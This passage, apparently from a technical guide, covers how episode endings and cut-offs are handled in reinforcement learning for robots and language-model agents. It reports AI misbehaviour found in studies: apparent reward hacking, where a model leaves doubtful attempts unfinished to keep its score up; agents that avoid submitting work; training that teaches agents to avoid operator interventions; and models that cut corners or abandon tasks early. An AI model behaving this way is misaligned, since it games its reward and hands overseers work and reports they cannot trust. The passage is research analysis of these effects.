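A program can also confuse a cut-off with the edge of a batch, where the episode continues in the next batch. Zehnder defines how to handle each case, including a cut-off that falls exactly on the edge of a batch:

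| What happens at this step | Flag | Source of the next value |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | terminated | None, the value is 0 |
| A cut-off inside the batch | truncated | The final state before the reset |
| The batch stops in mid-episode | neither | The state the agent has just reached |
| A cut-off on the last step of the batch | truncated | The final state before the reset |

Treating the edge of a batch as a termination can cause larger errors than mishandling the time limit. The four-legged robots mentioned earlier were trained with 24 steps per batch and up to 1,000 steps per episode, so a full episode crosses about 41 batch edges. If each edge counted as a termination, the upright robot's value estimate would settle near 20 instead of 100, by the earlier formula for one-step updates.

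The opposite mistake is to count the next value twice. TD(λ), a method that mixes recorded rewards with estimates, splits the next value into two parts. A share of 1 − λ enters the target directly, and the rest enters through the running sum of later targets. With a next value of 80, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the parts are 4.0 and 75.2, which add up to the correct 79.2. At a cut-off, the running sum has to stop, so the program adds the whole 79.2 directly. If it also lets the sum continue, it adds 154.4. This mistake is easy to make when a cut-off falls on the last step of a batch, because both rules seem to apply.

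### Endings the agent can bring about

An agent can't hurry or delay a time limit, but it can fall over, crash, reach a goal or provoke an operator into pressing the stop button. The value that the program gives to such an ending then affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent earns c on every further step, γ = 0.99, and a termination is worth 0:

- carry on: c + 0.99c + 0.99²c + … = 100c
- end now: 0

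If c is positive, the agent should delay the end of the episode, and if c is negative, it should seek the end, like the humanoid robot in the previous section that did better by falling. Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the sign of c. For example, a walking robot that loses 0.3 points per step for effort has a future return of −30, but adding 1 to each step's reward raises that to 70. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward would not change which behavior is best. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that when continuing is uncertain, the added constant becomes a reward for survival.

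*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) uses a simulated pendulum to show what can happen when rewards are negative. Each step was penalised, and the episode ended if the pendulum strayed too far. The optimiser could get stuck on a solution that drove the pendulum out of bounds, which ended the penalties. The paper recommends a penalty for termination or a bonus for each step survived, and describes the danger as underrated. Such bonuses are still in use. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings.

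A bonus for surviving can also be too large. If reaching a goal gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, while each step survived gives 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 gets a higher discounted return by waiting outside the goal forever.

Rewarding the ending itself can also hurt performance. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an image generator that revises its pictures and may declare itself done after any round. The best results came from a penalty of 0.5 for declaring a wrong picture finished. Adding a bonus for stopping on a correct picture and a penalty for editing one made the rewards favor stopping once a picture was more likely right than wrong. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were wrong pictures the model had declared finished.

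### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In imitation learning, nobody writes the reward by hand, so its sign is easy to overlook. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied methods that train a discriminator network to tell an expert's moves from the agent's. The discriminator's output D is close to 1 for moves that look like the expert's and close to 0 for others. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains from every extra step. Another, log(D), is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode early.

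The positive version worked surprisingly well on Hopper because a constant positive reward, which carries no information about the expert, is enough to teach a robot not to fall. When Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every move, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score.

The same reward fails when the expert finishes quickly. In a three-state example, the expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, earning 0.3 and 0.477. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.477. With γ = 0.99, the detour has a discounted return of 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's route.

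Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by learning a reward for the end instead of assuming that it is worth 0. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters after a termination and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. If the expert's demonstrations end there, ending looks like expert behaviour to the discriminator and earns a suitable reward. On robot arm tasks with human demonstrations, agents trained with the uncorrected positive reward failed completely, while those trained with the corrected method learned quickly. The correction relies on accurate flags, because the program should add the absorbing state after a termination but not after a cut-off.

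*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a task may have several terminal states, only some of which count as success. The absorbing state is the same after either outcome, so its learned reward can't favour success over failure.

### Emergency stops

The simulated moon lander described earlier stopped landing reliably because its program recorded emergency stops as terminations. The stops carried no penalty, but at each one the lander lost the reward implied by its existing policy, which the training method adds to any new reward.

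In its main experiments, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* recorded each stop as a truncation with a penalty of 1. The lander then succeeded in 99% of test runs, even when the simulated expert reacted up to 64 steps late. But recording stops correctly doesn't give the agent a goal. A version that learned only to avoid stops, without the existing policy as a guide, succeeded in 62% of runs with no delay and in 2% or fewer with delays of 32 steps or more. In another test, where the expert stopped only fast descents near the ground, this version avoided the ground altogether.

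Even when a stop is recorded correctly, the agent never sees what would have followed. When false alarms interrupted about 99% of otherwise good flights, the better method's success rate fell to 61%.

### Collisions that don't end the task

The same question arises each time a robot crashes while practising without human help. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically examined how collisions should end episodes in robot navigation. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) studied this in *ReBound* with a one-tenth-scale model race car. After a crash, a fixed controller backs the car away from the wall and driving resumes, so the crash delays the car but doesn't end the task.

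On their small simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average, and the car's value away from the walls was about 26. With γ = 0.99, and assuming the car is worth 26 again after recovery, there are three possible next values for the step that causes a crash:

| How the program records the crash | Next value in the target |
|---|---|
| Termination | 0 |
| Cut-off, ignoring the recovery time | 0.99 × 26 = 25.7 |
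| A single transition lasting 39 steps | 0.99³⁹ × 26 = 17.6 |

The last row shows the ReBound method. The reward already deducts 3 points for a crash at the track's top speed of 3 metres per second. Recording the crash as a termination adds a hidden penalty of 17.6. Honda and colleagues point out that this hidden penalty grows as recovery gets faster, although a quick recovery should make a crash less serious.

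ReBound earned the highest return on all three simulated tracks. The plain cut-off did worst of the three learning methods on every track, because recovery seemed to take no time and the car drove too aggressively. On the small track, test runs ended in a crash 3% of the time with ReBound, 70% with terminations and 100% with plain cut-offs.

The larger penalty led to more crashes than ReBound's smaller one. Honda and colleagues found that when a crash counts as a termination, the correct value drops to almost zero just before the wall. The network smoothed out this drop, so its estimates were least accurate where accuracy mattered most. ReBound's target drops by only about a third, which is easier to learn.

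ReBound's gains come partly from the new target and partly from subtracting a running average from every reward to keep the value estimates stable. Without the subtraction, it did worse than terminations on all three tracks, by margins that ranged from slight to large, though still better than plain cut-offs. With soft actor-critic as the underlying algorithm, ReBound helped on two tracks and hurt on the third. On the real car, it averaged 2.0 metres per second compared with 1.4 for terminations, but the researchers trained each method only once. The method also assumes that the car can recover, so a crash that wrecks it still counts as a termination.

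### Testing an implementation

Most of these errors don't crash the program, but small artificial environments can reveal them:

1. Count the rewards. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an environment that pays t points at step t and terminates at step 5. Every episode should have length 5 and return 15. A return of 10 means that the last reward is missing, and 16 suggests that the first reward of the next episode has slipped in.
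2. Inspect the last transition. Use the step count as the observation and cut the episode off after ten steps. The last stored transition should go from 9 to 10. If it goes from 9 to 0, the program has stored the wrong successor. An extra one from 10 to 0 is the false transition that next-step resets produce.
3. Check the value at a cut-off. Pay 1 point per step, show the same observation every time, cut off after ten steps and set γ = 0.9. The estimate should settle at 10. With one-step updates, 5.3 means that the program treats cut-offs as terminations.
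4. Repeat the third test with batches of seven steps. The estimate should still settle at 10.
5. Make a termination fall on the same step as the time limit. The target should be the reward alone.
6. In the real task, add a small constant to every reward and train again. If episodes become clearly longer or shorter across several random seeds, the agent is probably responding to the value of the ending as well as to the task.

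## Handling unfinished attempts when training language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model is the agent, the text so far is the state, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode is one attempt at a task, called a rollout. In mathematics and programming, the only reward usually comes at the end, when a program checks the result. Each rollout has a maximum length, and may also have limits on turns and clock time if the model uses tools. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a recipe for training a model to repair software, allows 196,608 tokens, 200 turns and one hour.

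A mathematics attempt that hits the limit contains no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong even if the model was one line from the solution. As in the robot example, a truncation is recorded as a termination. Partial-episode bootstrapping would solve this, but it needs a value estimate, which many of the methods used for language models don't learn.

The most common of these is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the program compares their rewards. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the attempt receives that same advantage:

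A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Nothing in GRPO predicts how an unfinished attempt would have ended, so the developer has to choose some other treatment.

### Failure, mask or rising penalty

The simplest treatment is to score a cut-off attempt as a failure, with a reward of 0. Another is to mask the attempt so that the model learns nothing from its tokens. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and its university partners, calls this overlong filtering.

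*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports separate tests of two versions of masking. Both set the advantage of a cut-off attempt to 0. One version still counts cut-off attempts as zeros in the group's average and standard deviation, while the other calculates both figures from the finished attempts alone.

Suppose a group of eight attempts has two correct answers, two wrong ones and four cut-offs. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the advantages are:

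| Treatment of cut-offs | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked, but counted in the average | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Masked and left out of the average | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A model that has almost run out of tokens could stop and answer, with a probability q of being right. If cut-offs count as failures, it should answer whenever q is above 0, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a missing one. If the program masks cut-offs but counts them in the average, answering has a positive expected advantage only when q is above 0.25, the success rate of the whole group. If it leaves them out of the average too, q has to be above 0.5, the success rate of the finished attempts. Below that level, training makes answering less likely, and the model can avoid a negative advantage by running past the limit.

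Scoring cut-off attempts as failures teaches the model to finish in time, but it may also learn to rush or give up. Masking these attempts puts less pressure on the model to finish. If they are also left out of the average, the model can even learn to run past the limit when it is unsure.

The way unfinished attempts are handled matters more when every token has equal weight in training, as in DAPO and Skywork-OR1. An attempt cut off at 8,000 tokens then has four times the influence of a 2,000-token answer. The original GRPO gives each attempt equal weight, so each token in a long attempt receives a smaller share of the penalty.

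DAPO also has a third treatment, a penalty that rises as the attempt nears the limit. If |y| is the attempt's length, L_max the limit and L_cache the length of the final stretch, the program adds the following to the reward:

- 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache;
- (L_max − L_cache − |y|) / L_cache, if |y| is in the final stretch;
- −1, if |y| > L_max.

DAPO set the maximum length, L_max, to 20,480 tokens and the penalty range, L_cache, to 4,096, so the penalty starts after 16,384 tokens. Before the penalty, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty range, so it earns 0.5. An answer that exceeds 16,384 tokens by a few hundred loses only a little, whereas under a hard limit a small overrun is scored the same as an endless one.

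The penalty is still steep. A model that uses the whole final stretch loses 1 point, as much as it would lose on average if its chance of being right fell by 50 percentage points. If it already has a 60% chance of being right when the stretch begins, it can't make up that loss by thinking up to the limit, even if it would then be certain of the answer. It should learn to finish at around 16,384 tokens in most cases, so the developer should choose both the start and the end of the stretch to suit the task.

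Combining this penalty with a mask can cause trouble, because an attempt that runs past 20,480 tokens avoids the penalty, while one that finishes just short of that length loses almost a full point.

### Why the experiments disagree

DAPO reports a gain from masking. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, with 32 tries at each problem. Plain GRPO, which penalized cut-off attempts, scored 30%. Masking those attempts raised the score to 36% and made training more stable. The rising penalty later raised the score from 38% to 41%. The developers added their changes one after another, so the second gain might have been different without the first.

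Such scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation on AIME of about 1.2 points for 32 tries and 0.7 points for 64, according to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). By that measure, DAPO's 6-point gain from masking is solid, but its 3-point gain from the rising penalty is less certain. These standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

He and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about masking. They start from a simple identity:

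accuracy = share of attempts finished × accuracy of finished attempts.

Overall accuracy is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those finished attempts, which in the group of eight above is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Training can raise either factor. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens at first overran in roughly 40% of its attempts. Over the first 100 steps, its overall accuracy rose because it finished more often, while the accuracy of its finished attempts fell sharply. Part of that fall may be harmless, since the attempts that used to overrun were probably on harder problems and now count as finished.

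Masking was meant to make training favour better answers over shorter ones. When cut-offs were left out of the average, finished attempts became more accurate, but the share of cut-offs kept rising and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this an apparent case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Judging by the arithmetic above, the model can probably keep its average high by leaving doubtful attempts unfinished. The version that counts cut-offs in the average gave results between those of this version and no masking.

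When He and colleagues tested the models with a limit of 32K tokens, all three treatments gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Training at 8K without a mask had cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, but both length and accuracy rose again once training moved to longer limits. They therefore used no mask in their final recipe.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* tested the same choice at four successive limits. At 8K, where about 30% of attempts overran at the start, masking helped noticeably. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K it did harm:

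| Test | Limit 32K, masked | Limit 32K, not masked | Limit 64K, masked | Limit 64K, not masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The limits in the table apply to the test. The largest gap is on the sixth version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The 1.2-point gap on AIME 2024 is barely more than chance would produce. All eight comparisons favour the model trained without a mask, but they are far from eight independent results because they compare the same two models.

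Whether the limit is part of the task explains much of this. If a model trains with a limit of 8K but will have 32K in use, the training limit is artificial, and penalizing overruns discourages reasoning that would be fine in use. If the limit is 32K in both training and use, an overrun is a real failure, and masking removes it from the training signal. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a model trained without the mask learns to write concisely enough to fit. Yet that model stayed ahead with a limit of 64K, where fitting matters less, so conciseness may be useful in itself.

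The results at 8K still conflict. Masking improved one model and not the other, although both descended from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and overran in a similar share of attempts. The training problems and several other settings differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

The benefit of masking cut-off attempts also depends on what they contain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained 8-billion-parameter models with limits of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where many of the cut-off attempts were sound reasoning that needed more tokens to finish. It did little at 20K, where more of them were repetitive text that would never have ended, so scoring them as failures was mostly fair.

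In models that had already been through instruction training, endless repetition made up a growing share of the overruns as training went on without a mask. With masking, that share fell and stayed low, even though the model was no longer penalized for repeating itself. *Tricks or Traps?* suggests that masking helps the model distinguish a completed answer from an interrupted one, and so learn when to stop, but it doesn't test that mechanism directly.

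The developer can avoid much of the problem by raising the limit, but long attempts take a lot of compute, so many recipes begin with a short limit. A study by He and colleagues compared training with a 16K-token limit throughout to starting at 8K and switching to 16K later. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and starting at 8K saved around 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps. On present evidence, a sensible default is to mask cut-off attempts while the training limit is well below the limit in deployment, but still count them in the group's average, and to drop the mask once the two limits match. If the share of cut-off attempts climbs during training, the mask is the first thing to check.

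### Agents that run out of turns or time

A coding agent edits files as it goes, so a program can test its work and give it a full reward even if the agent never declares it finished. Together AI's coding agent *DeepSWE* (2025) gets 1 point if its changes pass a set of tests and 0 if they don't. Its training masks every attempt that reaches the maximum context (the most text the model can take into account at once), the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit. Together AI calls this compact filtering.

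Compact filtering is meant partly to withhold rewards from unfinished attempts. Suppose an agent repairs the fault in its first 10 steps, doesn't notice, and changes random files until it runs out of steps. If the tests still pass, GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same positive advantage, including those that made the random changes. Over many attempts this reinforces careless behavior, and Together AI found that the reward could eventually collapse. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, compact filtering prevented or delayed the collapse. Together AI also argues that an agent that can earn a reward only by submitting its work has a reason to test it thoroughly first.

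The same rule gives the agent a reason not to submit at all, because a failed submission lowers its score and running out of steps does not. Scoring all unsubmitted work as 0 would also remove the accidental rewards, while still giving the agent a reason to finish. Together AI only compared training with and without the filter, so its results don't show whether filtering or scoring unsubmitted work as 0 is better.

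Masking unfinished attempts is most justified when the limit is on clock time. A slow attempt may be the fault of the agent or of a busy server, and Together AI's training ran so many test environments at once that the software managing them crashed. Punishing the agent for such delays would add noise to its training. Developers still use masks at very long token limits. NVIDIA's recipe for software repair uses overlong filtering at 196,608 tokens, although NVIDIA researchers had found it harmful at 32K in mathematics. The tasks are different enough that both choices could be right.

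Cutting an attempt short can also help, if the rest of it would have been useless. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, trained models on puzzles in which the agent has to ask questions to find hidden information. An agent that loses track tends to repeat itself until the limit, and this long tail lowers the credit for the good questions it asked earlier. Their method stops an attempt when progress stalls. They also tried stopping attempts at random, with a fixed probability at every step. In one task, the agent had to identify hidden circuits:

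| When training stops an attempt early | Correct answers after PPO training |
|---|---|
| Never | 61.7% |
| After 3 turns without progress | 77.8% |
| After 4 turns without progress | 79.3% |
| At random, 10% chance per step | 69.0% |
| At random, 20% chance per step | 57.5% |
| At random, 50% chance per step | 13.2% |

Even a few random stops improved the result, presumably because they removed some of the useless steps at the end of attempts. With a 50% chance of stopping at each step, only about one attempt in eight gets through three steps, so the agent hardly ever sees what its questions lead to. Random stopping made much less difference on a second task, estimating a user's taste in films, where scores ranged from 39.0% to 44.7%, compared with 42.0% without early stops.

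Zou and colleagues also tested how badly timed stops affect credit assignment. They took a model already trained with PPO, kept only its successful attempts, and cut some of them off at turn 3 of a possible 10. The more attempts they cut, the lower the average advantage of the first 500 tokens, which contain the agent's early questions. Training on such attempts would discourage exploration that had led to success. A drop was almost guaranteed, because each cut removed a reward that the full attempt had earned. The researchers measured only the advantages and didn't retrain the model, so the scores for random stopping are better evidence of how much harm early cuts can do.

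### Summarising the context so that the run can continue

When the limit comes from the context window, the agent may not have to stop. In context compaction, the agent writes a summary of its work once the history reaches a set length and then continues from the summary. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write the new context as

h̃ = (I, m, last k exchanges),

where I is the original task, m is the summary, and an exchange is one action and the response to it. In their experiments, k was 1. The agent had a window of 32K tokens and could compact its history up to three times, which gave it about 128K tokens in all. Compaction therefore moves the limit further away without removing it, and the agent also had a maximum of 100 or 200 steps, depending on the task.

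Training now has to teach the model to write good summaries. A summary that omits an important detail may cause a failure dozens of steps later, and GRPO gives it the same advantage as everything else in the attempt. RECAP adds a more direct signal. After each compaction, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens when it has the summary with those it assigns when it has the full history. The total difference is the distortion,

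D = Σ KL(π(· | h̃) ‖ π(· | h)),

where h is the full history, π gives the model's probabilities, and KL is a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The sum runs over the tokens of the actions after the compaction. A summary with a low D gets a higher reward.

The later tokens also get an extra advantage, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability with the full history to its probability with the summary. If a token has a probability of 0.4 with the full history and 0.2 with the summary, its extra advantage is log 2, or 0.69, before weighting. Training then makes that token more likely after the summary, as it would have been with the full history.

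Jiang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults:

| Training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no compaction | 128K | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| GRPO with compaction | 32K | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32K | 62.8% | 51.1% |

RECAP recovered most of the loss on the first test and about half of it on the second. The gain on the software faults is more reliable, because RECAP's score on the research questions varied by 3.9 points between test runs. The model trained on 128K windows did considerably worse when it worked with short windows and summaries, so an agent that will compact its history in use should also do so in training.

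For a method with a value estimate, a compaction resembles the edge of a batch, because the run continues afterwards. *CompactionRL* (2026) builds on PPO and trains the actions and the summaries on the same task reward. Its version of generalised advantage estimation works across the segments between compactions, although the paper describes this as an approximation to assigning credit over the full run. With the window size held fixed, the method improved results on two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The gains didn't consistently carry over to agents using a single window without compaction.

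Carrying value from one segment to the next is easier than estimating it at the final limit, because the attempt continues and the next segment's outcome can correct the estimate. At the final limit, the estimate would be least reliable for very long attempts, which need it most, because few of them finish.

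## Checking whether a language-model agent can track its limit

A robot can receive the time left as one of its numerical inputs. A language-model agent more often reads the limit in a sentence at the start of its task, such as 300 seconds, and has to keep count from there. The conversation doesn't show how much time has passed, and the agent can't see directly how many tokens it has used. If it loses count, it may keep its usual pace in the last minute or rush with most of its budget left. Anyone who studies an agent's behaviour near a limit therefore also has to check how close the agent thinks the limit is, because an agent that stays careful to the end may be well behaved or may not know that the end is near.

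### A negotiation against the clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, and each had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth. The longest vacation gave the candidate 4,000 points and reduced the manager's score by only 1,200, while the starting date mattered more to the manager, so a good deal traded one for the other. Either side could walk away and take an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

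Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The program charged every message for the time it would take to say aloud, at 150 words per minute, as well as for the time the model took to produce it. The agents knew the speaking rate but had no clock. In one version they learned the limit once, at the start. In the other, each incoming message also began with the number of seconds left. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, closed the following share of deals, with 100 negotiations behind each figure:

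| Limit | Told the limit once | Given a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

Overall, the countdown raised the rate from 4% to 32%. It hardly changed the value of the offers or the number of words exchanged, but the agents accepted more readily. For an offer of the same value under the same limit, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high with the countdown.

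When the limit was a number of messages instead of seconds, the same model closed 98% to 100% of its deals, even with only five messages. The timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, so most of them were long enough for a deal. A lack of bargaining skill therefore can't be the main cause of the failures. But a message limit is also easier to handle, because a long message uses up no more of the limit than a short one and the agent can count messages in the transcript. Sehgal and colleagues therefore treat this as a diagnostic contrast, not a matched comparison.

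The result held without the simulated speech delay. With a limit of 30 seconds, the countdown raised the share of pairs that reached a deal from 1% to 84%. With limits of 120 seconds or more, nearly every pair reached a deal with or without the countdown. In a second, harder scenario about hiring an animator, no pairs reached a deal without a countdown and at most 5% did with one, which is too few to conclude much.

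### What the other reminders rule out

A countdown shows the agent how much time is left and reminds it of the deadline at every turn. Sehgal and colleagues tried to separate these two effects.

In the urgency condition, each incoming message opened with a note that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency, but the note didn't say how much time was left. This produced more deals than the countdown, most clearly at 360 seconds, so the model can respond to a deadline without being given a figure. But the note was the same early in the negotiation as at the end, so an agent could follow it without tracking time, which makes this condition a poor test of whether the agent knows the time. An agent that hurries from the start may also settle for worse terms, but the paper reports only how many deals closed in this condition.

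Two further conditions were tested on three models in May 2026. In one, the agents were reminded of the total limit at every turn but not told how much time was left. In the other, they were told to estimate, before each message, how much time was left. The baselines had shifted since the original experiment, so the figures are comparable only within a batch.

| Batch | What the agents received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
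|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit stated once | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| 1 | Total limit repeated every turn | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | Countdown | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | Limit stated once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| 2 | Instruction to estimate the time left | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| 2 | Countdown | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

Repeating the total limit gave about a quarter of the countdown's benefit for GPT-4.1, a fifth for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and none for GPT-5-mini. If the agents had only forgotten a limit mentioned many messages earlier, the reminder should have helped much more.

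The instruction to estimate told the agents to guess the number of words exchanged so far, divide by 2.5 words per second, and subtract the result from the limit. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with this instruction than with an exact countdown, possibly because the instruction also told the agents to choose their strategy based on the estimate, which the countdown did not. The model evidently could work out the time well enough but didn't do so unprompted.

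The method may have misled GPT-5-mini because it counts only speech. The model's original negotiations without a countdown averaged 378 words, or 151 seconds of speech, under limits that averaged 300 seconds. Much of the remaining time presumably went on reasoning, at about 1,500 tokens per message, so the formula would have made the agent think it had far more time than it did. But this can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed the speaking delay, GPT-5-mini closed at least 95% of its deals without the instruction and between 21% and 60% with it. If the formula stayed the same in that test, it would have made the remaining time seem shorter, which should have hurried the agent.

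Sehgal and colleagues ran the original comparison on ten model configurations, and the countdown brought a statistically significant improvement in five. Some of the other results provide little evidence about whether the model can track time. GPT-5 spent about 1,800 tokens on reasoning before each message and sent only 2.5 messages per negotiation, so it rarely closed a deal with or without the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off closed no deals, which the paper tentatively attributes to weak bargaining. But its messages averaged more than 200 words, and 200 words take 80 seconds to say aloud, so it may just have talked for too long. A test with a limit on the number of messages could separate the two explanations, but the paper reports that test only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest.

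### Context anxiety

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and act as if the end were near when it isn't. "Context anxiety" is the informal name for a model giving up or rushing because it wrongly estimates that it is running out of room. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten, so it is easy to calculate how long the answer needs to be.

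Six models each attempted 30 puzzles at nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks, and had to write out every move. Another model then checked their reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write. Failed attempts with such a remark counted as driven by anxiety, and the rest as caused by a lack of ability.

| Model | Share of failures attributed to anxiety |
|---|---|
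| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

After allowing for differences between models and puzzle sizes, attempts with such remarks were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. Even when correct, they used about 2,300 (54%) more tokens. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, attempts with such remarks were again less accurate, but the correct ones were shorter than the rest.

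According to the paper, models give up because they overestimate how much text a solution needs. In attempts that showed anxiety, the models' token estimates were 24% too high on average, and in the others they were 19% too low. But the researchers got these estimates by showing the model a finished solution and asking how many tokens were in the final answer, excluding the reasoning. This measures how well a model counts text it can already see, while a decision to give up would depend on how much text it expected to need beforehand.

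Giving up could cause the bad estimates rather than result from them. An abandoned attempt leaves a short answer, and a model that always guesses a middling number will guess too high for short answers and too low for long ones, which matches the paper's results.

Some of the worry was also justified. By the paper's figures, a move takes about 25 tokens on a Claude model, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks need about 102,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token limit on both Claude models. Judging by the accuracy figures for each size, 12-disk puzzles make up about a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures. Even if all of those were sensible refusals, anxiety would still account for about 59% of the remaining failures, so the finding holds for this model.

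This result is less secure for models with low shares. The researchers compared the automatic detector with the consensus of three people on 50 attempts, and the detector wrongly flagged 21% of the attempts that the consensus labeled free of anxiety. The three people agreed only moderately with one another. A share of 5% or 11% is therefore hard to tell from zero. The detector also can't distinguish a model that estimates it has run out of room from one that rates a thousand lines of moves as a poor answer.

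As a remedy, Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on reasoning from correct attempts that contained no such remarks. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. The rate of detected anxiety fell from 0.28 to 0.12 at five disks and from 0.63 to 0.34 at seven.

Accuracy improved much less. The percentages are based on 30 puzzles per size. The model solved 25 instead of 23 at five disks and 2 instead of 1 at seven, so halving the complaints at seven disks revealed hardly any hidden ability. On small grids, a task absent from its training, it solved 9 instead of 1. But a comparison model trained on all correct attempts, including the anxious ones, solved 7 of these grids, so most of that gain came from learning from correct reasoning in general. The comparison model solved only 14 of the five-disk puzzles, against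 25 for the model trained without the anxious examples, and this is the best evidence for removing them.

### Devin and the imagined limit

The name "context anxiety" comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that Devin's overall test scores rose by 12% when Cognition moved it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model worked so differently from earlier ones that Cognition had to rethink the agent's design.

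Nolan (2025) quotes Cognition's more detailed account in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. As the context window filled up, the model began to summarise its work and make decisions faster. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though plenty of room remained. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise.

Cognition enabled a context window of a million tokens but stopped the agent at 200,000, and the shortcuts disappeared. The report gives no figures, but the fix works as an experiment because it changed only the apparent limit and kept the usable context at 200,000 tokens. This is better evidence of what caused the shortcuts than an estimate collected after the task is over.

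Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own coding agents. An engineering post explains that compaction alone wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with handover notes. This worked but made each run slower and more complicated. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer wrapped up early, and the resets had become "dead weight", as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* puts it. A workaround for a misjudged limit is therefore worth testing again whenever the model changes.

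Developers can also correct an agent's beliefs about its limit in the prompt. A sample prompt that Anthropic published in 2025 tells the model that its context will be compacted automatically and that it should save its progress and not stop early. This suits a run that can continue after compaction. If the money or time runs out at that point instead, the prompt would encourage the agent to leave its work unfinished.

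### What current models see

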